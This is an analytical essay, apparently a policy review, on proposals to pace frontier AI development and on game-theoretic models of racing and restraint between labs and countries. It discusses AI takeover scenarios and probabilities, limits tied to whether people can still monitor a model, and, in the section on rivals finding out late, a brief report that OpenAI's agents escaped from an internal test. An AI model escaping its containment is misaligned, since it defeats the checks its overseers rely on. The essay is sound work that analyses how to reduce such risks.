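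Developers can also allow for the curse without creating a joint body. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious each member of a group should be if both the true values of possible steps and the errors in judging them have a standard deviation of one. Someone deciding alone should go ahead when their estimate is above zero. In a group of two, each member should go ahead only when their estimate is above 0.54, and in a group of four, only when it is above 1. But this works only if every member does it. If four developers raise their thresholds and a fifth does not, the fifth will still go ahead whenever its own estimate is above zero.

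Their model also assumes that a step is equally good or bad whoever takes it. People who want America to press ahead deny this. And deferring to a group can suppress people who are right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would probably have objected. A joint body for AI could reduce this danger by restricting what companies train and release while leaving their staff free to publish warnings.

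### What the main proposals would do

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, which asks for the least, calls for work on the "technical and governance tools" for pacing but not for a slowdown now. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thinks this let people sign without agreeing on how great the danger is or whether it is time to act.

An early count he quotes found that nearly 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with about 3 per cent at OpenAI and 2 per cent at Google. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, Axios reported. xAI was notably absent. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found the wording too soft, and remarked that a bridge would close immediately if experts disagreed this much about whether it would collapse.

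About a week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommended starting with American rules, because the US government could impose them without waiting for another country to agree. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers, leaving none for training.

A longer-lasting rule could require companies to spend, say, 70 per cent of their computing power on customers and 25 per cent on safety research, leaving 5 per cent for making models more capable. Regulators can't easily tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish the code and results from the 25 per cent, with limited exceptions. A company that used this share to improve its models would pay the whole cost and give the results to its competitors. Alternatively, the government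 could bar companies from using an AI model in their own AI research until at least nine months after it finished training.

The AI Futures Project thinks the best option in principle is for the government to limit each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, as estimated by outside assessors, to a maximum of, for example, 1 per cent a month. This is also the hardest option to carry out. Even at that limit, three companies would have a combined risk of about 42 per cent over 18 months, which the group acknowledges is high. In its worked example, AI takes over irreversibly in 75 per cent of cases if development continues at full speed, and American rules reduce this to about 40 per cent while keeping the country ahead of China.

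The group estimates that China is four to eight months behind now but would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because Chinese companies would have less American work to copy. American rules alone could therefore gain about a year at most.

AI Futures Project proposes a deal between the United States and China, called Plan A, to gain more time. In its scenario *AI 2040*, which it offers as a recommendation rather than a forecast, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under the plan, as *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes it, each country declares its computing power, and the whole world temporarily stops training new models. After long negotiations, training resumes on condition that frontier companies publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, though not to the weights. If one government objects to a line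 of research, the two governments discuss whether to ban it.

To discourage either country from leaving the deal, China builds its new data centres in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia, where the other could easily seize them. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own chips rather than let the other take them. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

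*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before they escalate. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns on the job, and American regulators want to ban the technique. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that also applies to the United States. The reviewer doubts that either government would give a rival so much power over its economy on these terms. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, but a dangerous AI project gives no equally clear sign.

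One of the scenario's creators replied that the group would gladly adopt a better procedure, and that even unstructured bargaining would be better than the present situation if each side could see the other's research. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the governments would sign.

A failed deal could also leave the world worse off. In Plan A, countries keep building data centres, and Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that this would make any race that followed much faster if the deal collapsed. This risk matters little to someone who thinks extinction is 99 per cent likely without a deal, but much more to someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent and expects a shortage of computing power to keep progress gradual.

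Amodei's five principles, published in November 2026, stay within American law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the details:

- Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they begin training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
- A government agency or accredited third parties would test models and audit companies. The agency could block a model's release, training or internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk to society.
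- Companies would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the agency could extend the wait.
- Safety and security standards would rise with a model's capabilities, and the agency could stop training or deployment at companies that failed to meet them.

Mowshowitz supports most of this but doubts the assessments would have much force, because he can't see how to specify a risk report that an unwilling company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with California's law while keeping the RSP as its real policy. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, thinks the principles don't go far enough, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a ban on AI too powerful for people to control (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown,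 Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026)).

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, out of concern that people might lose control of even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Altman and Brockman would raise the limits as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. For the first threshold, it would have to show that people could still monitor the model. OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

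OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested something similar eight days earlier. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) noted that his version left open what the safety milestone was and who would verify it. The later statement is clearer about the milestone, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) observed that it leaves open the role of governments.

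| Proposal | Who decides | What triggers a limit | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| AI Futures Project's American rules | US government | AI that can fully automate coding, or possibly sooner | Auditors inside companies, backed by government penalties |
| Plan A | US and Chinese governments, by bargaining | Signing the deal, then objections to particular research | Both governments, by inspection and the threat to computing power |
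| Amodei's principles | US agency, under a new law | Unacceptable risk, or safeguards that lag behind capability | The agency |
| OpenAI's capability limits | "Society", by no stated procedure | Agreed capability thresholds | Not specified |

A company deciding whether to hold back needs to know what will happen to a rival that does not. Only the AI Futures Project and Amodei offer an answer, and only Plan A would bind China. American rules alone could remove the unilateralist's curse among American companies, but not among countries. As Bostrom and colleagues point out, when every country follows only its own laws, the country most optimistic about a risky step is the most likely to allow it.

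### Whether the incumbents would write the rules

Some entrepreneurs suspect that leading companies want regulation because it would keep competitors out. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and use them to shut others out. He also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)).

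The proposals give smaller companies some protection. In June 2026, Anthropic published a framework that would cover only developers that trained a model with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research (The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*). A start-up that makes videos with AI would almost certainly be exempt. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they comply with the new rules. A company seeking only legal protection would be unlikely to ask for that.

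But the framework would gradually replace the computing threshold with one based on capability, because dangerous models will probably become cheaper to train. This makes sense for safety, but a new company could face the full cost of compliance just as it begins to compete with the leaders. So the objection is weak when applied to small companies that build on other people's models, but stronger when applied to the next company to reach the frontier.

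Le Pogam's worry about officials is also reasonable, because the White House shut off Anthropic's models in June on disputed grounds. But it used existing powers, and a law with clear procedures could make such decisions harder to abuse. The choice of rule also matters. The AI Futures Project notes that a rule setting a fixed share of computing power would apply equally to every frontier company, whereas an official could use a subjective risk assessment to punish a company the government disliked.

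Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, goes further and argues that AI companies should not pace themselves at all. He accepts that Amodei is sincere, but thinks Amodei's September proposals all benefited Anthropic and that the company would revise them if they got in its way. He would rather have the government enforce existing law, and cites the former antitrust official Lina Khan, who says the Federal Trade Commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

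His most specific criticism is of embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it. He also raises the problem of pay, having seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth as much as the people beside them, he expects them to eventually apply for jobs at the company. If the company's backers pay them competitive salaries, he does not consider them independent. He expects the result to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in scandal.

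The record so far is less bleak than that, since METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded before Anthropic did that the company had crossed its threshold for automated research. But METR could not make Anthropic act on her view. Amodei's November principles partly adopt Karpf's position by making evaluators mandatory and giving a government agency the power to block. Amodei also wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". The principles are a good answer to the complaint that nobody would enforce the rules, but Anthropic would still have a large part in drafting them.

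These complaints raise the question of who should have a vote. If only companies able to build dangerous AI can vote, the vote excludes everyone who considered building it and decided it was too dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem for votes of any kind, and suggest that the people a decision affects may deserve a vote too. They also ask whether a member that intends to go ahead regardless of the result should get to vote on what the others do. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz replies to people who object to giving any group such power. He thinks that keeping AI under human control requires some group to choose a path deliberately, and that the useful task is to find the best way to do it. That is a fair reply to people who want no joint body, but it does not settle who should sit on one.

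### Whether American limits would hold China back

Limits designed in Washington can look to Beijing like a way to keep China in second place. The Huxiu commentary on "braking" AI made this complaint, and Amodei's proposals give it some support. InfoCom reports that, besides rules for American companies, he wants to protect the American lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and ending remote access from China to data centres.

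The pacing rules would bind only American companies, so they would not entrench American dominance. If China kept going at full speed, the rules would help it catch up. The export controls, however, would hold China back. A Chinese official could therefore welcome the pacing rules and object to the export controls, but politicians in Washington may accept the rules only if they also get the controls.

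In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman finds the same difficulty in Plan A. The plan would attract China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, but these are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. If a deal instead preserved a decisive American lead, he thinks Beijing would see it as "technologically enforced containment".

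One of Plan A's creators answers that the country falling behind has more reason to want a deal, so China should be interested while America leads. This depends on China believing it will keep falling behind and that a gap of months could be decisive. The critical review of Plan A points out that China leads in areas such as batteries, industrial robots and electricity generation, and may not think it needs rescuing.

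Supporters of a treaty can also accept that it has drawbacks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) concedes that its proposed agreement would give up America's technological lead and that inspections might leak sensitive information, but argues that a race to superintelligence would be more dangerous. This argument is more candid than promising each side a net gain, but it will persuade only governments that already take the danger seriously.

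### First steps for a single laboratory

All of these bodies need somebody else's agreement, but a laboratory can do some of the groundwork alone. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose that every developer publicly answer three questions. The first is who inside the organisation can stop a system and who answers for letting it go ahead. The second is who outside checks the decision and what that person can do if they disagree. The third is what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it.

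Rosenbacke and colleagues want laboratories to give answers that outsiders can test. Each answer must name a responsible person, give the date when the arrangement took effect, include a number that others can measure, and describe a stop that somebody has used or tested under observation. If nobody has ever stopped anything, the laboratory should say so. They think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them. They also want laboratories to publish how long it takes to build a system and how long to check one.

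Anthropic could apply this to its 14-day wait without consulting anyone. It could name the person who decides which research is exempt, record each challenge to those decisions, and publish how many decisions changed as a result. It would lose little by going first, because it would not have to slow down any further or reveal how its models work.

Rosenbacke and colleagues studied 50 older mechanisms of control and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. One example is the cord on a Toyota production line that lets any worker stop the factory. This is encouraging, but mechanisms that lasted are easier to find than rules that one organisation tried and nobody copied, so the list may make acting alone look more successful than it usually is.

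Publishing these answers would also make a later joint body easier to build, because rivals could see how the others made decisions and where their judgements differed. Publishing them would not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, so Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a second step, a contract that gives an outside supervisor the power to stop a system, followed eventually by a law. A laboratory could sign such a contract alone, but its rivals would be free to carry on whenever the supervisor stopped its system.

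## When restraint holds without an enforcer

Without an outside supervisor, a laboratory's rivals will hold back only if they have their own reasons to. An arrangement is *self-enforcing* if no party gains by leaving it, so it can last even if nobody can punish those who leave. Economists and political scientists have built several mathematical models of when a race to develop a dangerous technology can end in such restraint.

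### How a shared disaster changes the prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing, no matter what the other does. Suppose two companies each earn 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it earns 4 and the other earns 1. Racing therefore earns a company 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival races. So both race and earn 2 each, when they could have earned 3.

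Now suppose that if either company races, there is a chance p of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Each company's expected earnings are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 3 | 1 × (1 − p) |
| Company races | 4 × (1 − p) | 2 × (1 − p) |

If p is below a quarter, a company does better to race whatever its rival does. If p is above a quarter, a company whose rival holds back should hold back too, because 4 × (1 − p) is less than 3. But a company whose rival races should also race, since it faces the risk of disaster either way. Holding back together and racing together are then both *equilibria*, meaning that neither company can gain by changing only its own conduct. Each company would like to hold back, but only if it is confident that the other will.

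Some company leaders talk as if they were in this second situation. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so" when asked whether he would favour a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each would do best by racing while the others paused, though a chief executive who preferred that would have little reason to admit it in public.

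Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Players can sometimes escape such a dilemma if they meet repeatedly and punish anyone who cheats. But Dasdan points out that they must be patient, expect to keep meeting indefinitely, and see perfectly what the others do, and he thinks AI developers don't meet these conditions. His argument also assumes that racing is the better choice whatever rivals do, and a large shared risk can make that assumption false. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 blog post by a philosophy teacher, sensibly includes sliders that let readers enter their own probability of doom, since two people who disagree only about the risk can reach different conclusions about whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

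### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

The simple game has only one round and two choices. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms change their speed at any time. The two economists wrote the paper in September, just after Amodei's call to pace the frontier, to find out when firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. Their model uses these quantities:

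| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A₁, A₂ | Each firm's capability, which grows at a speed the firm chooses, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) |
| X | The safety threshold, meaning the capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle |
| g | The speed at which X rises, which is fixed and lies between 0 and 1 |
| D | The distance of the more capable firm above the threshold, or the higher of A₁ and A₂ minus X |
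| λ | The hazard, or rate at which disaster strikes while D is above zero |
| α | The rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profit |
| β | The rate at which its rival's capability lowers its profit, which is smaller than α |
| r | The discount rate, or how much less a firm values profit the later it arrives |

The first firm earns profit at the rate e^(αA₁ − βA₂), and the second firm's rate follows the same formula with the capabilities A₁ and A₂ swapped. There is no risk when the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard starts at some level and may rise as D grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A model that is too capable for current safety methods remains dangerous even if its developer stops there, so a pause ends the risk only when safety catches up.

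Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. In the first, both firms race at full speed forever. In the second, a *pacing strategy*, each firm's behavior depends on who is ahead. A firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader races to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. That distance can be zero, in which case the leader slows down immediately, and in some circumstances the leader does best never to stop. When the firms are level, they race if they are below the threshold, advance at speed g if they are on it, pause if they are slightly above it, and race if they are too far above it.

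Under this strategy, the leader gives up its lead, and in return its rival will settle at the safe speed too. Anthropic's Appendix A is almost the opposite, since a leader's first duty to delay lapses as its rival gets close.

Which behaviour can last depends on the *effective hazard*, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual, possibly rising, risk. There are three regions:

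| Effective hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

The cutoffs make sense if the hazard is constant. If a leader on the safety threshold slows from full speed to g for a moment while its rival keeps racing regardless, it gives up profit growth at the rate (1 − g)α and avoids a risk of λ. The leader gains if λ is larger than (1 − g)α. This is why racing cannot last in the top region, where the leader would slow down even if its rival never did.

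When two firms slow down together, each loses less because the other's progress does less harm to its profits. Slowing then costs each firm only (1 − g)(α − β). Joint pacing fails below this lower cutoff. Risk depends only on the frontier, so a firm that races alone from the threshold faces the same risk as if both had raced, and it earns at least as much. If joint racing is worth more than joint pacing, either firm can therefore do better by breaking away.

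In the middle region, both firms would prefer pacing, but a leader cannot bring it about just by slowing down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader on the threshold, slightly ahead of its rival, tries pacing until the rival draws level. If the rival then paces too, both stay safe for good, but if it keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a brief period of safety. The leader's payoff is then 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, about 1.5 per cent less than the 0.3448 it would have received by racing from the start. This small loss is enough to keep a firm racing if it expects its rival to race.

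This partly supports both sides of the argument over whether a leader should restrain itself first. Supporters of going first are right that a rival may follow out of self-interest, without any agreement. Anthropic's reason for making its promises conditional is also sound, because in the middle region the same slowdown can be worthwhile or wasteful, depending on what the rival does next.

### A worked example with constant risk

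Suppose the two firms are level and exactly on the safety threshold, and the hazard above it is constant at λ. Measure all values in units of each firm's current yearly profit. If both pace forever, profits grow at the rate g(α − β) with no risk of disaster, and each firm's future is worth

1/(r − g(α − β)).

If both race forever, profits grow faster, at the rate α − β, but the firms also face the hazard, so each firm's future is worth

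1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

Let r = 0.25, α − β = 0.2 and g = 0.5. All values in this example are illustrative. Pacing is worth 1/0.15, or 6.67. Racing is worth 10 if λ is 0.05, and 4 if λ is 0.2. The two are equal at the lower cutoff, λ = (1 − 0.5) × 0.2 = 0.1.

A firm deciding whether to break away has to compare pacing with what it would earn by racing against a rival that is still pacing, rather than compare joint pacing with joint racing. What it would earn depends on how soon the rival notices and how it responds. If the rival notices at once and races from then on, the firm that broke away never builds a lead. In that special case the two comparisons give the same answer, and the threat of a permanent race is enough to keep both firms at the safe speed whenever joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing.

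The joint values also don't show whether racing could last, because they depend only on α − β, while the upper cutoff depends on α itself. At a hazard of 0.2, if α is 0.3 and β is 0.1, the upper cutoff is 0.15, so only pacing can last. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, the cutoff is 0.25, so the firms could also get stuck racing. Pacing is worth 6.67 and racing 4 in both cases. The second pair of firms compete harder for the same customers, which makes a race harder to leave.

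Faster safety research helps restraint hold. If the rate of safety progress, g, rises from 0.5 to 0.75, both cutoffs halve, because firms that pace give up less growth. Even at a hazard of 0.05, joint pacing is then worth as much as joint racing. Fudenberg and Koh find that patience also helps when the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, because the worst risks of racing come late. But when the hazard starts near zero and grows steadily, no rate of safety progress below the firms' maximum speed rules out racing altogether.

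Whether restraint holds also depends on where the firms start. With a hazard of 0.2, two evenly matched firms that have overshot the threshold will pause for up to about two years to let safety catch up. If safety needs longer than that, they race, because waiting would mean giving up too much growth while still being exposed to disaster. With a hazard of 0.12, they will pause for at most about seven months. So firms that could have paced from the threshold may be unwilling to return to it once they have passed it.

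### When rivals find out late

Firms rarely see each other's progress immediately, because a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it, and rivals see the capability only at deployment. During the lag, a firm that secretly races builds up a lead of (1 − g)L over a rival that is still pacing, and the rival cannot erase that lead by racing once it finds out.

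With α = 0.3, β = 0.1 and a hazard of 0.12, breaking away is worth 6.16 if the lag is one year. That is less than the 6.67 from pacing, so the firm stays. With a lag of five years it is worth 6.99, and the firm leaves. The longest lag at which pacing can hold depends on the hazard:

| Hazard | Value of joint racing | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 6.67 | None |
| 0.11 | 6.25 | 1.4 years |
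| 0.12 | 5.88 | 3.2 years |
| 0.14 | 5.26 | 9.8 years |
| 0.15 or more | 5 or less | Any lag |

A lag of a few months would make little difference in this table, except near the lower cutoff. But the result is very sensitive to how much firms gain at each other's expense. If α is 1.2 and β is 1.0, the joint values do not change, but at a hazard of 0.12 the longest workable lag falls from 3.2 years to about three months. Anthropic had a Mythos-level model for around four months before it released one to the public. In a market that competitive, two firms with a four-month lag could not rely on each other to pace, even though both would gain from pacing.

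Joint racing remains an equilibrium no matter how short the lag is. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by hosting embedded evaluators. How well evaluators and other methods can reveal that progress in practice is a separate question.

The version with a lag assumes that a capability creates neither profit nor risk until the firm deploys it, which does not fit the events of 2026. OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test, and Anthropic's worries about automated research concern models that its own staff use. If internal models are dangerous from the start, a firm that races in secret bears the risk before it earns any profit, which should make cheating less attractive. Its rival may also be exposed to a disaster it had no chance to foresee.

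### Why the models disagree about transparency

The earliest formal model of an AI race supports nearly the opposite conclusion about openness. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a level of capability at random between 0 and μ, then chooses a level of care from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its care, and the team with the highest score wins. A winner with a care level of 0.7 has a 70 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds another team's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as it would mind a disaster).

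When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race and cutting corners gains little. When μ is small, a reckless team can easily beat a more capable one. Applying the paper's formulas to two teams gives these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
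| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Risk is always lowest when the teams know nothing about their own or each other's capability. A team that doesn't know its chances has little reason to take risks, but it has a strong reason to if it learns it is weak. Learning the other team's capability can raise the risk further, because if the two teams are close, the leader has to skimp on safety to avoid being overtaken. But in the third row, where enmity is moderate and recklessness helps a team win, it is safer for both teams to know both capabilities than for each to know only its own. So even this paper, which is known for warning about too much information, does not show that openness between rivals is always harmful.

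In that model, the most capable team that also takes enough risk is certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, using a number, m, for how *decisive* a small advantage is. If m is zero, the race is a coin toss. As m grows, the side with the slightly better score becomes almost certain to win. They find that open information is more dangerous than private information when enmity is high and m is large, as in the second row of the table, but safer when m is lower. With the values they plot, the change comes at m = 6, where a side with a lead of 0.1 in score wins about 65 per cent of the time.

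When the result depends partly on luck, a team gains less by cutting corners. Two rivals who discover that they are close then have less reason to sacrifice safety, and rivals who discover that they are far apart both face less pressure to race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles and kept the true number secret. The secrecy made the race worse, because the US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961, when it learned the truth, the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. The Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957, by contrast, openly showed that the two countries were close, and the United States sped up its own programme. The cases fit the theory well but do not test it, because the researchers chose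 them as illustrations and used only one for each combination of secrecy and gap between the rivals.

Whether AI development is decisive in this sense depends on what people think they are racing for. In the commercial race of 2026, the lead changes every few weeks and the second-place company still makes money, which suggests that m is fairly low and that openness should help. Aschenbrenner thinks a small lead in superintelligence could settle who dominates the world, which implies a very high m. If he is right, publishing each side's exact position could be dangerous.

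A larger difference between these models and Fudenberg and Koh's is when the players choose. In the two older models, each team chooses its level of care once, so what it learns about a rival can change how desperate it is but can't help it reward restraint or punish a breach. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep adjusting their speed and earn profits the whole time, so each can respond when the other speeds up. The older papers are also about knowing how capable a rival is, while pacing depends on knowing whether a rival is still holding back. An arrangement that confirmed that a rival had slowed down, without revealing exactly how good its models were, could provide most of the benefit with less of the danger.

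Openness can cause trouble between firms that do not trust each other, even if they can respond to each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) models two firms that can never restart once they stop, and the risk ends when both have stopped. Each firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay, and fears that its rival may be a "crazy type" that will never stop.

Two such firms can stop together at an agreed moment, or one can go first and hope the other follows. Faster news makes going first safer. But it also means a firm loses less by breaking an agreement to stop together and racing on until it has proof that its rival has stopped. In the paper's illustrative example, where each firm sees only an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational, stopping together works when news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive. When news takes between 0.6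 and 2.3 units, neither method works and both firms race until the disaster. When news is faster still, going first is worthwhile.

Transparency does have this drawback, but only in a narrow range of cases. In the same illustration, it arises only if each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational between about 7 and 12 per cent. Someone who takes "China won't pause" literally would put the chance even lower. At that level, neither method of stopping works unless the news arrives very quickly, and if trust is low enough, no amount of transparency will work.

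### How many can hold together

When more than two parties are involved, some can join an agreement while others stay out. Economists call such a coalition *stable* if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. The economist Scott Barrett developed this test for environmental treaties, which also lack an outside enforcer. In Barrett (1995), *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), he considers ten identical countries that share a pollution problem. When one country cuts pollution, all ten benefit, but only that country pays for the cut. Treaty members choose how much to cut so as to maximise their combined benefit, while each outsider maximises its own.

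| Members | Benefit to each member | Benefit to each outsider | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 182,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

Only three countries sign. A fourth would get 5,600 as a member, but it can get 6,200 by staying out and benefiting from the other three's work. If all ten signed, each would want to leave, because it would get 32,600 outside the treaty instead of 20,000 inside. The three-country treaty achieves about 12 per cent of the gain from full cooperation.

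The number three depends on the costs and benefits Barrett assumes, and other assumptions give anything from no members to all of them. But when many countries share a problem, he finds that a large treaty forms only if it achieves little more than the countries would have done without it. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, reaches much the same conclusion with a second model, in which countries meet repeatedly and can punish each other. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, adds that the number of countries that can sustain full cooperation varies with the problem, from fewer than three to as many as 200.

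Restraint looks easier to sustain for AI than for pollution in one way, though harder in another. A country that leaves a pollution treaty still enjoys the cleaner air that the others provide. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk depends only on the frontier, so a firm that leaves and races ahead gets no protection from its rivals' restraint and exposes itself, along with everyone else, to the full danger. If the two-firm values in the worked example held for five equal developers with a hazard of 0.2, and the others responded at once, a developer that left would exchange a future worth 6.67 for one worth 4, so none would leave and the agreement would need no enforcer.

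But the same feature makes a partial agreement almost useless. Three of Barrett's ten countries can still clean up some of the pollution. If four of five AI developers hold back and the fifth races at the frontier, however, the risk is the same as if all five had raced. An outsider well behind the frontier, as China is, adds no danger until it catches up.

Having more developers can also reduce safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more into speed and less into safety. Once the market passes a critical size, firms race even though they expect reaching artificial general intelligence to leave them worse off. Armstrong and colleagues likewise find that extra teams usually add to the danger. Mergers would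 help in both models, though they would also concentrate power.

A country that is behind may need a reason to join a pact of restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, the follower agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, but when the prize for being first is large, it works only if the gap between the two countries is the right size. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a follower that is weak, or only moderately hostile to the leader, will leave a risky technology alone until it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of that model showed that a larger gap reduces risk when hostility is low and increases it when hostility is high. This weakens the case for the United States building a long lead over a rival it treats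 as an enemy, because the country left behind may take the greatest risks.

The terms of an agreement also affect how tempting it is to leave. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on building controls into AI chips, argues that an agreement is more stable the less a country can improve its chance of winning the race by breaking it first. It is also more stable the more it reduces the chance of catastrophe, because a country that leaves then gives up more safety. The AI Futures Project proposes reducing the advantage of breaking an agreement first by having each country build data centres where the other can seize them.

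### What the models leave out

All these models assume that the players agree on how dangerous the technology is. In the worked example, the firms' choice depends on whether the hazard is above or below 0.1 a year, which nobody can measure. If one firm believes the hazard is 0.2 and the other believes it is 0.05, the first will prefer pacing, but the second will race and may not believe any threat the first makes. This is the unilateralist's curse again, and resolving it would require better evidence about the risk rather than better monitoring of the firms.

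The firms also count only their own profits. With a hazard of 0.05, both prefer racing, although there is an even chance of disaster within 14 years. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that firms would find it easier to pace if they cared about losses to others. In their model, the risk of a disaster that killed many people but left the firms in business would not restrain the firms. Self-enforcing restraint may therefore be much weaker than the public would want, and a regulator could be useful even if no firm ever cheated.

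Firms in the September model also cannot influence safety progress. Real companies can speed it up, as Anthropic is trying to do by moving staff to alignment and security. They can also use AI to speed up capability research, whereas the model has a fixed top speed. With recursive self-improvement, a firm that raced in secret for three months might build a lead that would otherwise take a year, so rivals would have to notice the racing much sooner. The model also leaves out distillation, which lets a follower advance faster when the leader does.

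*Racing to Ruin* mostly assumes that risk ends when development does, but its conclusion considers what happens if the danger remains after every firm has stopped. In that case, a high but steady risk doesn't slow the race, because a firm faces it whether it stops or not. Only a risk that keeps growing gives a firm a reason to stop. Raising the overall level of danger can even prolong the race, since a firm that expects to be wiped out anyway has little to lose. Models that are already on the market or stolen could create this kind of lasting risk.

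The biggest gap may be in the middle region, where both racing and pacing can last. Fudenberg and Koh show that each is stable once firms expect it, but not how firms that expect a race could come to expect restraint. Public promises might change those expectations, and so might a slowdown by the leader that its rivals believed would last. A joint body with no power to punish might also be enough, if it could get every developer to slow down on the same day and promptly tell each one that the others had.

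## Whether rivals can check each other's restraint

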